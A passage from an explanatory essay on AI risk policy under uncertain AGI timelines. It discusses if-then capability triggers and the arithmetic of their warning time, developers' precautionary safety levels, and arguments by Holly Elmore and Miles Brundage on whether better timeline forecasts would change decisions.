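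One reader reasonably asked whether policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high, since a policy can pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test and still be far too weak. In the government's example, a measure that yielded 20 in both cases would be better than nothing but much worse than the original mixed plan. The test also rules out every precaution that helps only in a disaster, such as fire insurance, which loses money if the risk of fire is negligible but which most homeowners buy anyway. The test is therefore a good way to find measures to adopt immediately, but failing it is a poor reason to reject a measure.

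### Waiting for a measured sign

Another way to avoid choosing a date is to decide now what to do when AI reaches a particular level of ability. In 2024, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described such plans as if-then commitments. One example is that if an AI system can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must delay the system until certain protections are in place.

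The water agency's revised plan worked the same way, with a gap between supply and demand as the trigger. Its managers could check every five years because water supplies change slowly. AI can change much faster, and a trigger for it has to leave enough time to prepare.

Suppose the danger begins when a system's capability, on some measure, has doubled four times since it set off the trigger, making it 16 times as capable. If capability doubles every seven months, the developer has 28 months of warning, enough for protections that take 24 months to build. If it doubles every 4.5 months, the warning lasts only 18 months and the protections arrive six months late. A developer that tests every six months could also discover that a system has passed the trigger almost six months late, and then the protections might not be ready in time even at the slower rate.

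In general, if preparation takes *L* months, testing can add a delay of *d* months and capability doubles every *D* months, the trigger must be below the danger level by a factor of

2^((*L* + *d*)/*D*).

For 24 months of preparation and a six-month delay, that factor is about 20 if capability doubles every seven months and about 100 if it doubles every 4.5 months. A trigger set that low would burden developers long before there was any danger, and they would be tempted to ignore it. If-then commitments therefore still require a forecast, but of how quickly AI will get from one measured level to another rather than of when AGI will arrive. Developers can base that forecast on more recent data and check it sooner.

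Companies have already acted on thresholds of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which its safety policy calls AI Safety Level 3. They were meant to make the model harder to steal and to limit the risk that people would use it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out. In July 2025 OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology under its safety framework. It did so as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

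Acting as soon as tests can't rule out a danger gains some time, much as setting the trigger lower would. But it helps only if the protections are nearly ready by then. If protections take two years to build and a developer starts on them only after an inconclusive test, it will have to hold the system back for two years or release it without them.

A company may also abandon its commitment. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, as the news site Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may lose its influence without delaying AGI by much. But the commitment no longer applies when several companies are close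 together, which is also when each has the strongest reason to rush. A government could solve that problem by imposing the same trigger on all of them, if it could verify the tests and cover foreign companies too.

### When a better estimate would change the plan

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks people who work on AI risk spend far too much time discussing timelines. She argues that someone's plans are too fragile if every new forecast changes them. She has seen people give up promising projects that might not reach their full effect until 2029, then spend months looking for something quicker and worse. In her view, they treat the median date as a deadline and forget that their work would still matter if AGI arrived later.

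A simple calculation supports her. Suppose a quick project does 3 units of good every year, starting this year, while a slow one does nothing for three years and then 10 units a year. Both stop being useful when AGI arrives, and AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. If that chance is 20%, the median is about three years away. Someone who counts only those three years would credit the quick project with 9 units and the slow one with none. Averaged over all possible arrival dates, the quick project is worth about 12 units and the slow one about 20. The slow project remains better unless the yearly chance is above 33%, which would put the median less than two years away, so the choice is the same whether the median is five years away or 15.

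Elmore proposes an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, until it is safe to continue. She says a pause works whether progress is fast or slow. Small changes in the forecast probably don't affect the case for it, but large ones could, because a pause delays whatever benefits better AI would bring. It would be much harder to justify pausing this year if AGI were certainly 80 years away. She considers a catastrophe too likely and too close to wait, so her case also relies on a rough judgement about timelines.

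Miles Brundage, then working on policy at OpenAI, made a broader version of the argument in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022). He accepted that timelines were important but thought that improving the estimates would help less than people expected. He argued that surveys and expert statements had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that more of them wouldn't persuade the remaining doubters. He also thought that most of the useful actions, such as better risk assessment, cooperation between companies and basic safety research, were worth taking on almost any reasonable timeline. He and his colleagues had correctly expected AI to get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but knowing this in advance hadn't helped them prepare very much.

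He later changed his mind because he came to believe that most policymakers won't act unless they think a problem is urgent. If it is urgent, somebody has to give them a credible explanation of why. The right policies may be the same for a wide range of dates, but legislators may adopt them only if they expect AGI soon, so a forecast can also be used to persuade them. Using forecasts this way tempts people to exaggerate, and officials who notice may stop listening.

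For the government choosing among its original three options, more research on timelines is worth paying for only if it could change the choice. Suppose officials put the chance of early arrival at 40%, so they favour the mixed plan, with an expected payoff of 69. A study that will move their estimate to either 35% or 45% is worth nothing, because they would choose the mixed plan after either result. Now suppose a study will move it to either 20% or 60%, with equal probability. At 20% they would switch to the slow build-up, with an expected payoff of 82, and at 60% to the crash programme, with an expected payoff of 72. The average is 77, so the study is worth 8 points.

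Elmore and Brundage are therefore right about most small revisions, but some decisions do depend on the estimate:

- **Research that takes decades.** If a medical technology will take 20 years to develop and matters only if AGI hasn't arrived by then, a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years leaves it with 10% of its value. A 40% chance leaves it with 60%, six times as much.
- **Very large purchases.** One reply to Brundage pointed out that some projects could absorb nearly all the money a group of donors has, such as funding a leading AI company. Doubling the chance that AGI arrives within ten years could double what such a project is worth, and decide whether to fund it at all.
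- **The level of a trigger.** A regulator that thinks capability doubles every seven months will set the trigger about five times as high as one that thinks it doubles every 4.5 months. If the slower estimate is wrong, the protections will come too late.
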